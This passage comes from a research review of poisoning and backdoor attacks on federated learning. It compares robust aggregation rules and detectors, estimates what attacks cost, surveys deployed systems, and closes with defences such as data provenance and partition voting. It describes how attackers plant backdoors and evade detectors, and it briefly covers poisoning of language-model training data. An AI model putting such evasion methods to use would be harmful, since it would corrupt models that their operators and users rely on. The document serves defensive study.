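FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and reduces the weight only of clear outliers. If there are none, it is identical to plain averaging. It therefore tolerates varied clients as averaging does, but also protects against extreme updates. The lower bound still applies, because an attacker who stays inside the tolerated range keeps full weight. Al-Masri argues that such an attacker can do only limited harm, but leaves tests of attackers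 who adapt to the rule or work together for future work.

Researchers have also renewed their interest in the plain average for a narrower threat, in which clients train on wrong labels. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies how well averaging withstands this threat when clients' data varies. Clients with wrong labels still follow the normal training procedure, so their updates are usually moderate in size, and averaging limits the damage.

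In *EnCAgg* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues assume that the server knows at least two clients to be honest, and they use the distance between two such clients' updates to estimate how far apart honest updates normally lie. Their method then tries to recover honest outliers that a simpler filter would discard. It assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other. That isn't true when an attacker copies an honest client.

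## Why does rejecting unusual updates also reject unusual honest clients?

If one hospital treats a disease that the others never see, its update will differ from theirs even though it is honest. Most robust rules give such an update less influence or none. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) show in *Attack of the Tails* that attackers can plant backdoors that affect only rare inputs, and that the rules that stop these backdoors can also shut out honest clients who hold rare data.

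### Backdoors aimed at rare inputs

Wang and colleagues studied backdoors that need no added trigger, because the model goes wrong on a rare but genuine kind of input. If $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting an input $x$, they call a set of examples "edge-case" when $P(x) \le p$ for every input in it and some small $p$. They simulated five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs and the attacker's answer |
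|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines aircraft, labelled "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled "1" |
| Large photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain traditional dress, with an unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled "negative" |
| Next word in a message | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens, completed with a negative word |

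The backdoors worked in all five tasks when only 0.5% to 1% of the clients were malicious. Wang and colleagues also tested defences on the photograph, digit and tweet tasks, with an attacker taking part in one round out of ten. If two of 200 clients were malicious, random selection would pick one of them about that often.

An attacker who could alter the update itself got past norm bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger by selecting only the malicious update. An attacker who could change only the local training data did less well. On the photographs, this attacker got past norm bounding and the geometric median rule but not Krum or Multi-Krum. Adding random noise to the shared model could also suppress the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy.

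Rarity helps the attacker, as it did with the barred sevens in Lycklama and colleagues' experiment. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attacks weakened, but they remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of those examples.

Rarity also makes a malicious update look like an honest one. Suppose an update has two numbers, one that affects common pictures and one that affects only the rare aircraft. Ordinary clients send about (1, 0). An honest client with pictures of the rare aircraft sends (1, 1), and an attacker who labels them as trucks sends (1, −1). Both updates are at a distance of 1 from the ordinary ones, so a rule based only on distance from the majority can't distinguish them. The server would need information about what the rare pictures show to determine which update is right.

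### Honest clients with rare aircraft

To see which clients the rules exclude, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, then recorded which clients' updates each rule accepted. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, never picked an update from a client with those pictures, honest or malicious. If it had picked at random among the 200 clients, it would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all of those ten honest clients for 100 rounds.

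Multi-Krum sometimes accepted updates from these clients, but only when several of the honest ones appeared in the same round, so that their updates had similar neighbours. With ten such clients among 200 and ten places per round, only about 8% of rounds would include two or more. When Wang and colleagues increased the random noise, accuracy also fell further on Southwest aircraft than on ordinary aircraft or the test set as a whole.

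In a second experiment, they gave 90 clients similar data and had all of them take part in every round. One honest client also received 588 correctly labelled pictures of aircraft from another airline, WOW. An attacker took part for 50 rounds with mislabelled Southwest aircraft. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the model's accuracy on the data of the worst-served and best-served clients:

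$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Krum rejected the attacker's updates, but also those from the honest client with pictures of WOW aircraft. The model then did badly on those aircraft, and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client and the ratio improved, but the model also learned the backdoor.

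The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, in which Krum selected none of the ten honest clients and Multi-Krum rarely accepted them. Krum uses one update per round, so in 50 rounds an ordinary client among about 90 would have a better than even chance of never being picked. The honest client in the second experiment was also extreme. An equal share of the 50,000 training pictures is about 556, so more than half of its data was WOW aircraft.

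### What the theorems cover

Wang and colleagues also connected backdoors, which require changing the model, with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an unchanged model gets them wrong. Their theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples also has a nearby version with a backdoor.

The proof looks for new weights in one layer of the network. With these weights, the layer has to respond to each unaltered rare input as the old layer responded to the altered one, and its responses to ordinary examples have to stay the same. Suppose that alterations smaller than $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool the model on $k$ rare inputs. Then suitable new weights $W'$ exist, and they differ from the old weights $W$ by at most

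$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is larger when the examples produce more clearly distinct responses in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two inputs with weights (2, −1) and one output, where a positive output means "truck". An ordinary truck that reaches the layer as (1, 0) gives 2, and a rare aircraft that reaches it as (0, 1) gives −1. Changing the second weight to 1 raises the aircraft's output to 1, so the model classifies it as a truck, while the ordinary truck still gives 2.

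The theorem requires the examples' representations in that layer to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. Most layers are too narrow to meet this condition for a full training set, but it isn't always necessary. If the small layer also had to handle an ordinary aircraft at (−1, 1), its output would change from −3 to −1, but the label would still be right. The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist, but not that an attacker could steer federated training to them while honest clients pull the model elsewhere.

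A second result concerns finding a backdoor in a finished model. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network ever gives a wrong answer is NP-hard, assuming the defender knows the right answer to every possible input. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all cases of an NP-hard problem quickly, and none exists unless P = NP.

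The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula, and the network gives a wrong answer exactly when its input encodes such a combination. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so typical backdoors may still be easy to find, just as many practical 3-SAT problems are easy to solve. The result also counts any wrong answer as a backdoor, and it doesn't cover a server that compares updates during training.

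Wang and colleagues add that a gradient-guided search can miss a backdoor that affects only a tiny region of the possible inputs. For example, a network might misbehave only when the average of its 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.75. A random input does so with a probability below $10^{-166}$, and everywhere else the output is flat, so the gradient can't guide the search. (The paper's proof sketch sets the threshold at 0.5, which half of all random inputs exceed, but the argument works with a higher threshold.) However, real pictures aren't random numbers, and a defender who suspects a particular kind of input can test it directly.

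### Detectors that look for similar updates

Some detectors, like FoolsGold, reverse Krum's assumption and expect malicious updates to be more alike than honest ones. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, build on this idea in three steps:

1. The server sorts the clients' updates to the model's last layer into two groups and suspects the group whose members are more alike.
2. It predicts each client's update from a running average of its earlier ones and suspects clients that depart from their own history.
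3. After removing suspects, it checks whether the remaining clients agree on the direction in which to move each parameter. If too few agree, it reverses the combined step for that parameter.

They simulated 20 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. These are the results with 30% of the clients malicious. Clients had similar data in the first two datasets and moderately varied data in the third:

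| Rule | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: attack success | Ten-class photos: accuracy | Ten-class photos: attack success | 100-class photos: accuracy | 100-class photos: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 92.3% | 100% | 78.1% | 77.5% | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| Median | 91.3% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 34.0% |
| FoolsGold | 91.9% | 39.5% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 57.8% | 43.0% |
| STAR-FL | 90.0% | 3.6% | 72.6% | 4.1% | 53.6% | 7.0% |

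STAR-FL stopped most of the attacks but lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. When Tabassum and Wu gave clients more varied data in the first two datasets, attack success rose to 20.1% on clothing and 13.0% on photographs, and accuracy on the photographs fell to 42.7%. They explain that malicious updates also become more diverse when the attackers' data vary. They give no results for plain averaging on the same data, so it's unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from rejecting honest clients.

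The assumption fails if there is only one attacker, or if several attackers make their updates differ. It also fails if honest clients are alike for a good reason. Three hospitals that specialise in the same disease may send updates that resemble one another more than the other clients' updates do, so the first step could flag them. In the main tests, that step flagged one of the two groups in every round, whether or not anyone was attacking. According to the paper's text, STAR-FL removes an update only if both of the first two steps flag it, but in the pseudocode it removes an update if either step does, which would exclude many more honest clients.

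The last step can also work against honest clients when they disagree. If six clients push a parameter up and four push it down, the margin is two, below the threshold of three or four that Tabassum and Wu use. The server then moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the clients' average update.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) describes FeRA, a detector that shrinks a flagged update to a tenth of its size instead of discarding it, so that an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes something. FeRA runs each client's model on 64 examples held by the server. It flags models whose internal responses vary unusually little and that closely resemble another client's. It separately flags unusually large changes in those responses.

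FeRA cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' rare-input backdoor from 89.8% to 0.9% when clients had similar data. But against an attack that deliberately varies its updates, the similarity test alone left the success rate at 95.5%, about the same as with no defence. The separate size test reduced it to 1.8%. The average success rate across eight attacks rose from 1.9% to 7.6% when Obioma and colleagues moved from strongly varied to extremely varied client data. They measured accuracy over the whole test set, and that accuracy would hardly change if the model failed a few honest clients with rare data.

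They also retested FoolsGold with ten clients who all took part in every round. The backdoor succeeded 69.2% of the time when client data were similar, but 20.3% when they varied. That fits the theory, since honest clients with varied data are less likely to be mistaken for colluding attackers. But with 100 clients and a different attack, the attack succeeded 68% to 77% of the time at every level of variety.

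### Detectors that learn what honest updates look like

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, try to avoid guessing which group is malicious. Their server spends the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds learning a profile of honest updates, on the assumption that no attackers are present yet. In each of these rounds it splits the updates into two groups by similarity and treats the larger group as normal. It records the average similarity score $\mu$ in that group and the standard deviation $\sigma$. In later rounds it accepts client $i$, whose score is $s_i$, only if

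$$d_i = \frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

for a chosen threshold $z$. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 2. The server then accepts scores from 0.6 to 1.0. A specialist hospital that usually scores 0.4 is four standard deviations away, so the server will reject it round after round.

Even earlier, in the opening rounds, the server leaves the smaller group of clients out of the shared model, treating their updates as outliers or low-quality. By GShield's own assumption, every client left out at that stage is honest.

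Sameera and colleagues tested 50 clients with varied data, half of which took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The researchers mainly measured recall on the attacked class, the share of its examples that the model still recognised. With 25% malicious clients and five opening rounds, GShield kept recall at 76.8% on one network-traffic dataset, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering detector called FLAME all fell below 0.3%. On the other three datasets, recall was between 83.7% and 97.9% with GShield and between 59.9% and 88.8% with the best alternative.

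These results are good for the attack they cover, but the attackers always arrived after the profile was complete. An attacker present from the first round could distort the profile, and a server that can't vet its clients has no obvious way to check that the opening rounds are safe. The profile may also go out of date. If a hospital with a new kind of patient joins in round 40, its honest updates will differ from the profile. The server might then exclude the hospital, and recall on the attacked class wouldn't reveal the exclusion.

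### Tests by other researchers

Two broader evaluations suggest caution about the results that designers report for their own detectors, though neither covers STAR-FL or GShield. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that studies of federated backdoors differ in the number of attackers, how often they take part and how varied the clients' data are. It also found programming errors, including a mistake in one attack's published code that made the code's version of a clustering defence much worse at spotting malicious updates.

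Studies also differ in whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. Dao and colleagues found that this greatly affects how well some attacks work and how long the backdoors last. Sharing data would presumably also make the attackers' updates more alike, and so easier for a similarity detector to catch.

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, used models that detect network intrusions to retest defences that compare clients with a small trusted dataset. They kept the trusted data separate from the clients' data, repeated each test six times and didn't give the defences the trigger. In their main test with a strong trigger, the backdoor succeeded at least 93% of the time under every defence reported for that test, and 95% of the time with no defence. Weak triggers were easier to suppress. In a separate test, giving their own defence the exact trigger cut the success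 rate from 49% to 12%, so a defence tested with that information can look much better than it would in use.

Tusar and Sazid also rebuilt a recent detector called P4P from its published description. Their version classified traffic slightly worse than plain averaging did and stopped almost no backdoors. They think it excluded honest clients with skewed data, but they blame details missing from the description rather than the method itself. In their tests, one defence appeared to have a large advantage after three runs, but the difference was no longer significant after six. The tables for STAR-FL and GShield give one figure per setting, with no range over repeated runs.

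### Protecting clients that the model serves badly

Excluding unusual clients doesn't guarantee fair treatment for the groups they represent. As *Fairis* (2026) points out, an attacker can make a model less fair while keeping its overall accuracy close to normal. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean don't measure fairness, so they treat these malicious updates as ordinary.

Privacy protection can add to the problem. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, combined the median rule with differential privacy, which limits each training example's effect on an update and adds random noise. Without the noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected type of network attack was 75% of the rate for the best-detected type. With strong noise, it was about 21%. Tory and colleagues regard the noise as the main cause. They used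 the median in all the tests, so they couldn't show how much the median contributed. The rarest type had only five examples, so its 20% detection rate means the model found one.

Fair federated learning gives more weight to poorly served clients. In one version, a client with error $F_i$ multiplies its update $\Delta_i$ by $F_i^q$. With $q = 1$, a client whose error is 2 gets four times the weight of one whose error is 0.5. This weighting makes the updates of poorly served clients larger, so a server that screens by size may mistake them for attacks.

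Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often that happens. Ten honest clients took part in each round, along with four malicious ones. An existing method called H-nobs screens updates by size. Another, BOBA, checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of what clients would learn from each class, but doesn't allow for the extra weight. FUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, does allow for it. The table gives the range of averages over four datasets, and "poorly served" means the fifth of honest updates with the highest error:

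| Screen | Poorly served honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 22.2% to 35.7% | 61.1% to 68.6% |
| BOBA | 0% to 5.6% | 14.3% to 36.8% |
| FUSE | 0% to 9.7% | 85.7% to 99.8% |

FUSE needs 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. The server uses them to calculate $g_c$, the direction in which learning class $c$ would move the model. For each client's update, it then finds the closest mixture $\sum_c a_c g_c$ with no negative $a_c$. It first rejects updates whose coefficients add up to far more than the median, then those that fit their closest mixture worst, until it reaches a fixed quota of rejections.

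Because of the quota, FUSE can reject an honest client for every attacker it misses. On news articles, it caught none of the malicious updates in Baruch and colleagues' small-shift attack, and instead rejected 68% of the poorly served honest ones. Setting the quota too high is also unfair. In one run on digits, the server was set to expect four attackers when there were none, and honest clients kept as little as 61% of their weighted influence after screening, compared with 84% when there were four. An attacker who imitated a plausible mixture of classes cut accuracy on photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%.

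FUSE's guarantees also assume that each class looks the same at every client and that only the proportions differ. This assumption allows a client to have many more aircraft than the others, but not a kind of aircraft that appears nowhere else, including in the server's 20 examples. The guarantees therefore don't apply to honest clients like those that Krum excluded in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

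## How exposed are federated systems in actual use?

Robust rules and detectors can shut out honest clients even when no one is attacking, so an operator needs to estimate how likely an attack is. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that researchers have greatly overstated the danger of untargeted poisoning. Many published attacks assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and many defences allow for up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

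### The price of a malicious phone

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for up to 0.1% of clients to be malicious in data poisoning and up to 0.01% in model poisoning. Model poisoning is harder because the attacker has to break through a phone's security and alter the training software. These limits come from surveys and a discussion among experts, not from counts of real attackers.

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or hijack a popular app. Buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scans and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An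 insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too.

The attack costs less when fewer phones take part in training. If a keyboard model for one language trains on a million phones, 0.01% is 100 phones, which cost $2,500. Attackers can also have motives other than money. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a company might want to lower a competitor's accuracy by a few points.

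### What plain averaging loses

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks on three tasks. These are the accuracies they report in their introduction for plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
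| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain because the paper's results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10. The model poisoning figures for the other two tasks are also hard to interpret, because those tasks had 1,000 and 5,000 clients by default, and 0.01% of either number is less than one client.

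Plain averaging does this well because the server picks only a few clients at random in each round. If a share $M$ of all clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ of them, the chance that a round includes no malicious client is about

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-M)^n$$

The handwriting task used 50 clients per round, so with 0.01% of clients malicious, a malicious client took part in about one round in 200. But training lasted 500 rounds, so the chance of at least one malicious client taking part during training was about 92%. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under plain averaging, one enormous update can ruin the model and stop it from learning anything further.

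Their results look better than this because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, including before the damage. That measure is fair if the operator tests saved copies of the model and goes back to the best one, but too generous if the operator releases whatever the last round produces. Cao and Gong (2022) similarly argue in *MPAF* that a hacked client picked near the end of training can do serious harm, and that even a small chance of this refutes the claim that plain averaging is robust.

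The case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, attacks on norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two. Norm bounding also takes little computation, since the server only has to measure the length of each update. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients.

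Some defences lowered accuracy more than the attacks did. With no attacker, Krum cut accuracy on the photographs from 86.6% to 46.9%, a loss of almost 40 points, whereas model poisoning under plain averaging had lowered it by 3.7 points. Also without an attack, accuracy was 81.1% with Bulyan and 84.2% with the median, while norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging.

Limiting how much data each client may use also helps. In the main data poisoning tests, a malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 bad examples, while honest clients had about 20 handwritten characters or 50 photographs each. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited malicious clients to 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust aggregation rules at realistic proportions of malicious clients. The effect under plain averaging varied by dataset. The server can't see how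 much data a client has, so the training program on the phone would have to enforce the limit. The limit works against an attacker who only supplies bad examples, but one who has altered the program can ignore it.

### Backdoors under random selection

All these results are about general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they note that simple mislabelling can plant one despite the best defences, even though it does not affect general accuracy. The rare-input backdoors described earlier worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious.

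Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions than usual. They simulated 100 clients with varied data, computing power and connections, and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random each round and combined their updates by plain averaging. The attackers could not see honest clients' updates or enlarge their own.

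Many earlier studies put a fixed number of attackers in every round, which Chen and colleagues show is a strong assumption. If ten of 100 clients are selected at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four among the ten. They also calculate a 0.001% chance of attacking for five rounds in a row, but that figure applies to one particular client. An attacker who controls ten clients has at least one selected in about two thirds of rounds, and in all of five successive rounds about 13% of the time.

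Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training because it can vary sharply between rounds. In idealised tests, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets. Under the realistic conditions, results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On hospital records, the rare-input attack by Wang and colleagues still worked consistently, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that proportion, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

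The study supports the view that idealised tests exaggerate the danger, but backdoors clearly survive random selection. It doesn't show what would happen on a network where 0.01% of phones were malicious, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, because the smallest share it tested was 1%. It also omits its results on general accuracy, which were incomplete.

### Fake clients cost less than hacked ones

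Instead of using $25 phones, an attacker can imitate many Android phones on one computer with free software, as Cao and Gong point out. These fake clients have no genuine data, but the shared model that the server sends them was enough for an attack. In every round, all the fake clients pulled the shared model towards the same bad model, so their effects added up. On shopping records, adding fake clients equal to 10% of the genuine ones cut accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, even though the server knew how many fake clients to expect.

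Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the costs. Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper that called the danger overstated. If a system has $N$ genuine clients, an attacker who wants fake clients to make up a share $M$ of the total has to add

$$f = \frac{M}{1-M}\,N$$

To make up 10% of a system with 1,000 genuine clients, an attacker would have to add 112 fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app and some real data. An attacker who needs 100 clients with real data would have to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 112 fake clients would cost $112.

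Fake clients did less damage than hacked ones but were still effective for their price. With the median rule and 10% malicious clients, accuracy on photographs fell to 49.0% with fake clients and 33.1% with hacked ones. Under a tight norm limit, it fell to 52.5% and 41.7%. A mixed attack used data from a few hacked clients to generate realistic examples for many fake ones. With 20% malicious clients, this attack needed only three hacked clients and about $300 to lower accuracy under the median rule to 11.7%. Using 200 hacked clients cost $20,000 and lowered it only slightly further, to 10.6%.

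These prices are assumptions, and they apply to a small system. By the same formula, an attacker would need 111 million fake clients to make up 10% of all clients in a system with a billion real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients from their analysis because they think a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Siri keep out fake clients on that scale, but think apps built on other companies' software may not. So the low shares of malicious clients are plausible for a large company that checks devices well, and much less so for a small app that lets anyone join.

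*XFED* (2026) proposes another way to control a large share of clients, in which malware infects many genuine devices and each one attacks without coordinating with the others. The paper describes this as more realistic than using fake clients, partly because malware has quietly spread across many devices before.

### One hospital among ten

In a federation of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, each hospital has 10% of the weight and takes part in every round. An attacker who controls one hospital has 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume at most for model poisoning on phones, and does not have to wait for the server to select that hospital.

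Shejwalkar and colleagues consider cross-silo systems safe. In their simulation with 50 institutions, a small share of the institutions' users, such as a bank's customers, supplied bad data. The attack had no effect under plain averaging, whether these users were spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. Institutions can also inspect the data they hold and remove suspicious records, which a phone maker can't do with the data on its users' phones.

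They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider it impractical. An outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there throughout training, and a member would have to breach a contract and might face prosecution. They distinguish such attacks from ordinary data breaches, which are brief and steal information without changing the systems.

This is a reasonable argument that such attacks will be rare among hospitals that know each other, but it is little help in estimating how much damage one would do. Lycklama and colleagues' attack on barred sevens needed only one client out of 30 in each round, and a federation of ten would give that client three times the weight. Contracts might discourage an attack, but they would not help the server detect one.

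### Which systems are in use, and how they protect themselves

Google, Apple and Meta have built federated systems for consumer devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's uses as next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies. Apple has used federated learning for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. Groups of hospitals have used it to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors together. The Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict which borrowers will fail to repay.

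Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. Only three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, include robust aggregation rules to protect against poisoning. All three offer Krum, which did badly on varied data even without an attacker. Several of the 14 are mainly for simulations, and the list covers only what the software supports, so operators may have left these rules off or built their own protections.

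*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system that had already trained models across tens of millions of phones, typically with a few hundred in each round. Phones took part anonymously, so Google's main stated protection was Android's remote attestation, in which a phone proves to the server that the device and the app are genuine. The engineers said this gave "some protection" against poisoning by hacked devices. They did not address what they called content farms, where someone uses many genuine, unaltered phones to steer a model. Attestation can't detect these farms because every phone would pass.

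Privacy measures also limit an attacker. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production Gboard language model trained on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy, which limits each user's influence much as norm bounding does. In the older Gboard system, a phone could also contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. But if the phone itself scales down its update to limit its influence, a hacked phone can skip that step, and secure aggregation hides the oversized update from the server.

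Google has since changed the system in a way that removes this weakness. Daly and colleagues report that phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them to sealed areas on Google's servers, where a program does all the training and Google's engineers can't read the examples. Google still calls this federated learning because *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had already proposed defining the term by its privacy principles instead of by where the training happens.

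A hacked phone in the new system can't send a manipulated update, because phones no longer compute updates, but it can still upload false examples. In principle, the program in the sealed area could check those examples before training, which no server could do when they stayed on the phone. However, Daly and colleagues describe privacy guarantees and do not present the system as a filter for poison. Google also has to publish the program in a public log, so an attacker could read the rules of any filter in it, although the company can load some settings and processing steps without publishing them.

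Intel's OpenFL, which Daly and colleagues also describe, instead puts sealed areas on the participants' own machines to guard against model poisoning.

The evidence on both sides of this argument comes from simulations, not from attacks on working systems. Bonawitz and colleagues describe incidents in production, such as phones training when they should not have and more phones dropping out than expected, but these were malfunctions. A successful attack might leave little trace. Google's 2019 system deliberately kept no log of individual updates, so engineers could not have checked them later to find an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A lack of reported attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that none had happened.

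### Language models and open participation

Large language models are hard to train on phones, which have limited memory, computing power and bandwidth. Xu and Zhang report that Google instead trains a small language model on Gboard users' phones and uses it to help judge which artificial examples, written by a large model, most resemble real typing. Google then gives those examples more weight when it fine-tunes the large model behind Gboard's proofreading feature.

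This arrangement limits what an attacker can do to the large model through a phone. Poisoned updates to the small model could change which examples get more weight, but they could not add a sentence to the training set. Developers can also read the artificial examples before using them, which they can't do with users' messages. An attacker might still shift the large model's style or vocabulary by favouring some examples over others, and a developer checking the examples one at a time would see nothing wrong.

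In open-participation training, by contrast, strangers lend computing power to train a language model over the internet. Participants usually have no contract with the organisers, so without strict admission checks one person could pose as many. But the organisers can choose and distribute the training text themselves. They can then repeat a random sample of a participant's calculations and compare the results, which is impossible when the data are private. They have to allow for small differences because different chips round numbers differently, and an attacker could try to hide small changes within that margin.

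## What can defenders do when contributions cannot be vetted reliably?

Organisers can recheck a sample of a participant's calculations without deciding in advance whom to trust. Other defences also work without identifying each malicious item. A developer can assess where data came from, limit how much any one contribution can change the model, or repair the model after training.

### Judging the source

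In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise developers to keep a signed record of where each piece of data came from and of every later change. Nobody can then alter the data unnoticed, and investigators can trace bad material to its source.

A record of where each page came from helps developers remove poison once somebody has found a bad source, though it doesn't stop poison from entering. Zhang and colleagues traced Poison Fountain's changing text through crawl records, which list the address of each page. A developer who had kept the addresses could delete everything from that source without having to recognise the text, but would have to retrain any model already trained on it.

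The agencies offer less help with general web crawls. They consider picking trusted domains ad hoc and insufficient, and instead adopt Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to accept only material that appears on many separate sites. This would exclude anything published on only one site, including most original writing. The agencies describe filtering by the builders of large models as "a best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it for now. A small developer who followed this advice would lose most of the text normally used to train language models.

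Two of their other suggestions are poorly suited to backdoors. The first is to add clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text hardly affected their backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues strengthened one by adding clean examples. The second is to treat sudden changes in a model's inputs or performance as a more likely sign of attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

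In later advice on AI supply chains, revised in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, to prefer reputable suppliers, and to ask for a list of the data sources behind a model. The Centre says attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no incident.

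NSA and its partners also want suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify this even if its data contained a new kind of poison that it cannot recognise.

Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance to treat parts of a page differently. Extraction software could separate visitors' comments from the site's own text, then delete them or filter them more strictly. By their counts, dropping every page that accepts comments from visitors without an account would remove only about 0.8% of the crawl. Most of the lost text would be informal discussion, some of which may exist nowhere else.

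Before their pages are scraped, site owners could reduce poisoning by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as riskier. But many crawled pages have no earlier copy, and most new comments are honest. Treating comments as riskier also doesn't protect against an attacker who owns the page.

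### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. Apply a fixed formula to each training example to assign it to one of $k$ groups. The result depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Put each question to all $k$ models and return the most common answer.

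An inserted example enters one group, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is certain to withstand

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead has to be one vote larger.) Suppose 11 models vote 9 to 2 for "cat" over "dog". Three poisoned examples can at worst make the vote 6 to 5, and "cat" still wins. A fourth could make it 5 to 6.

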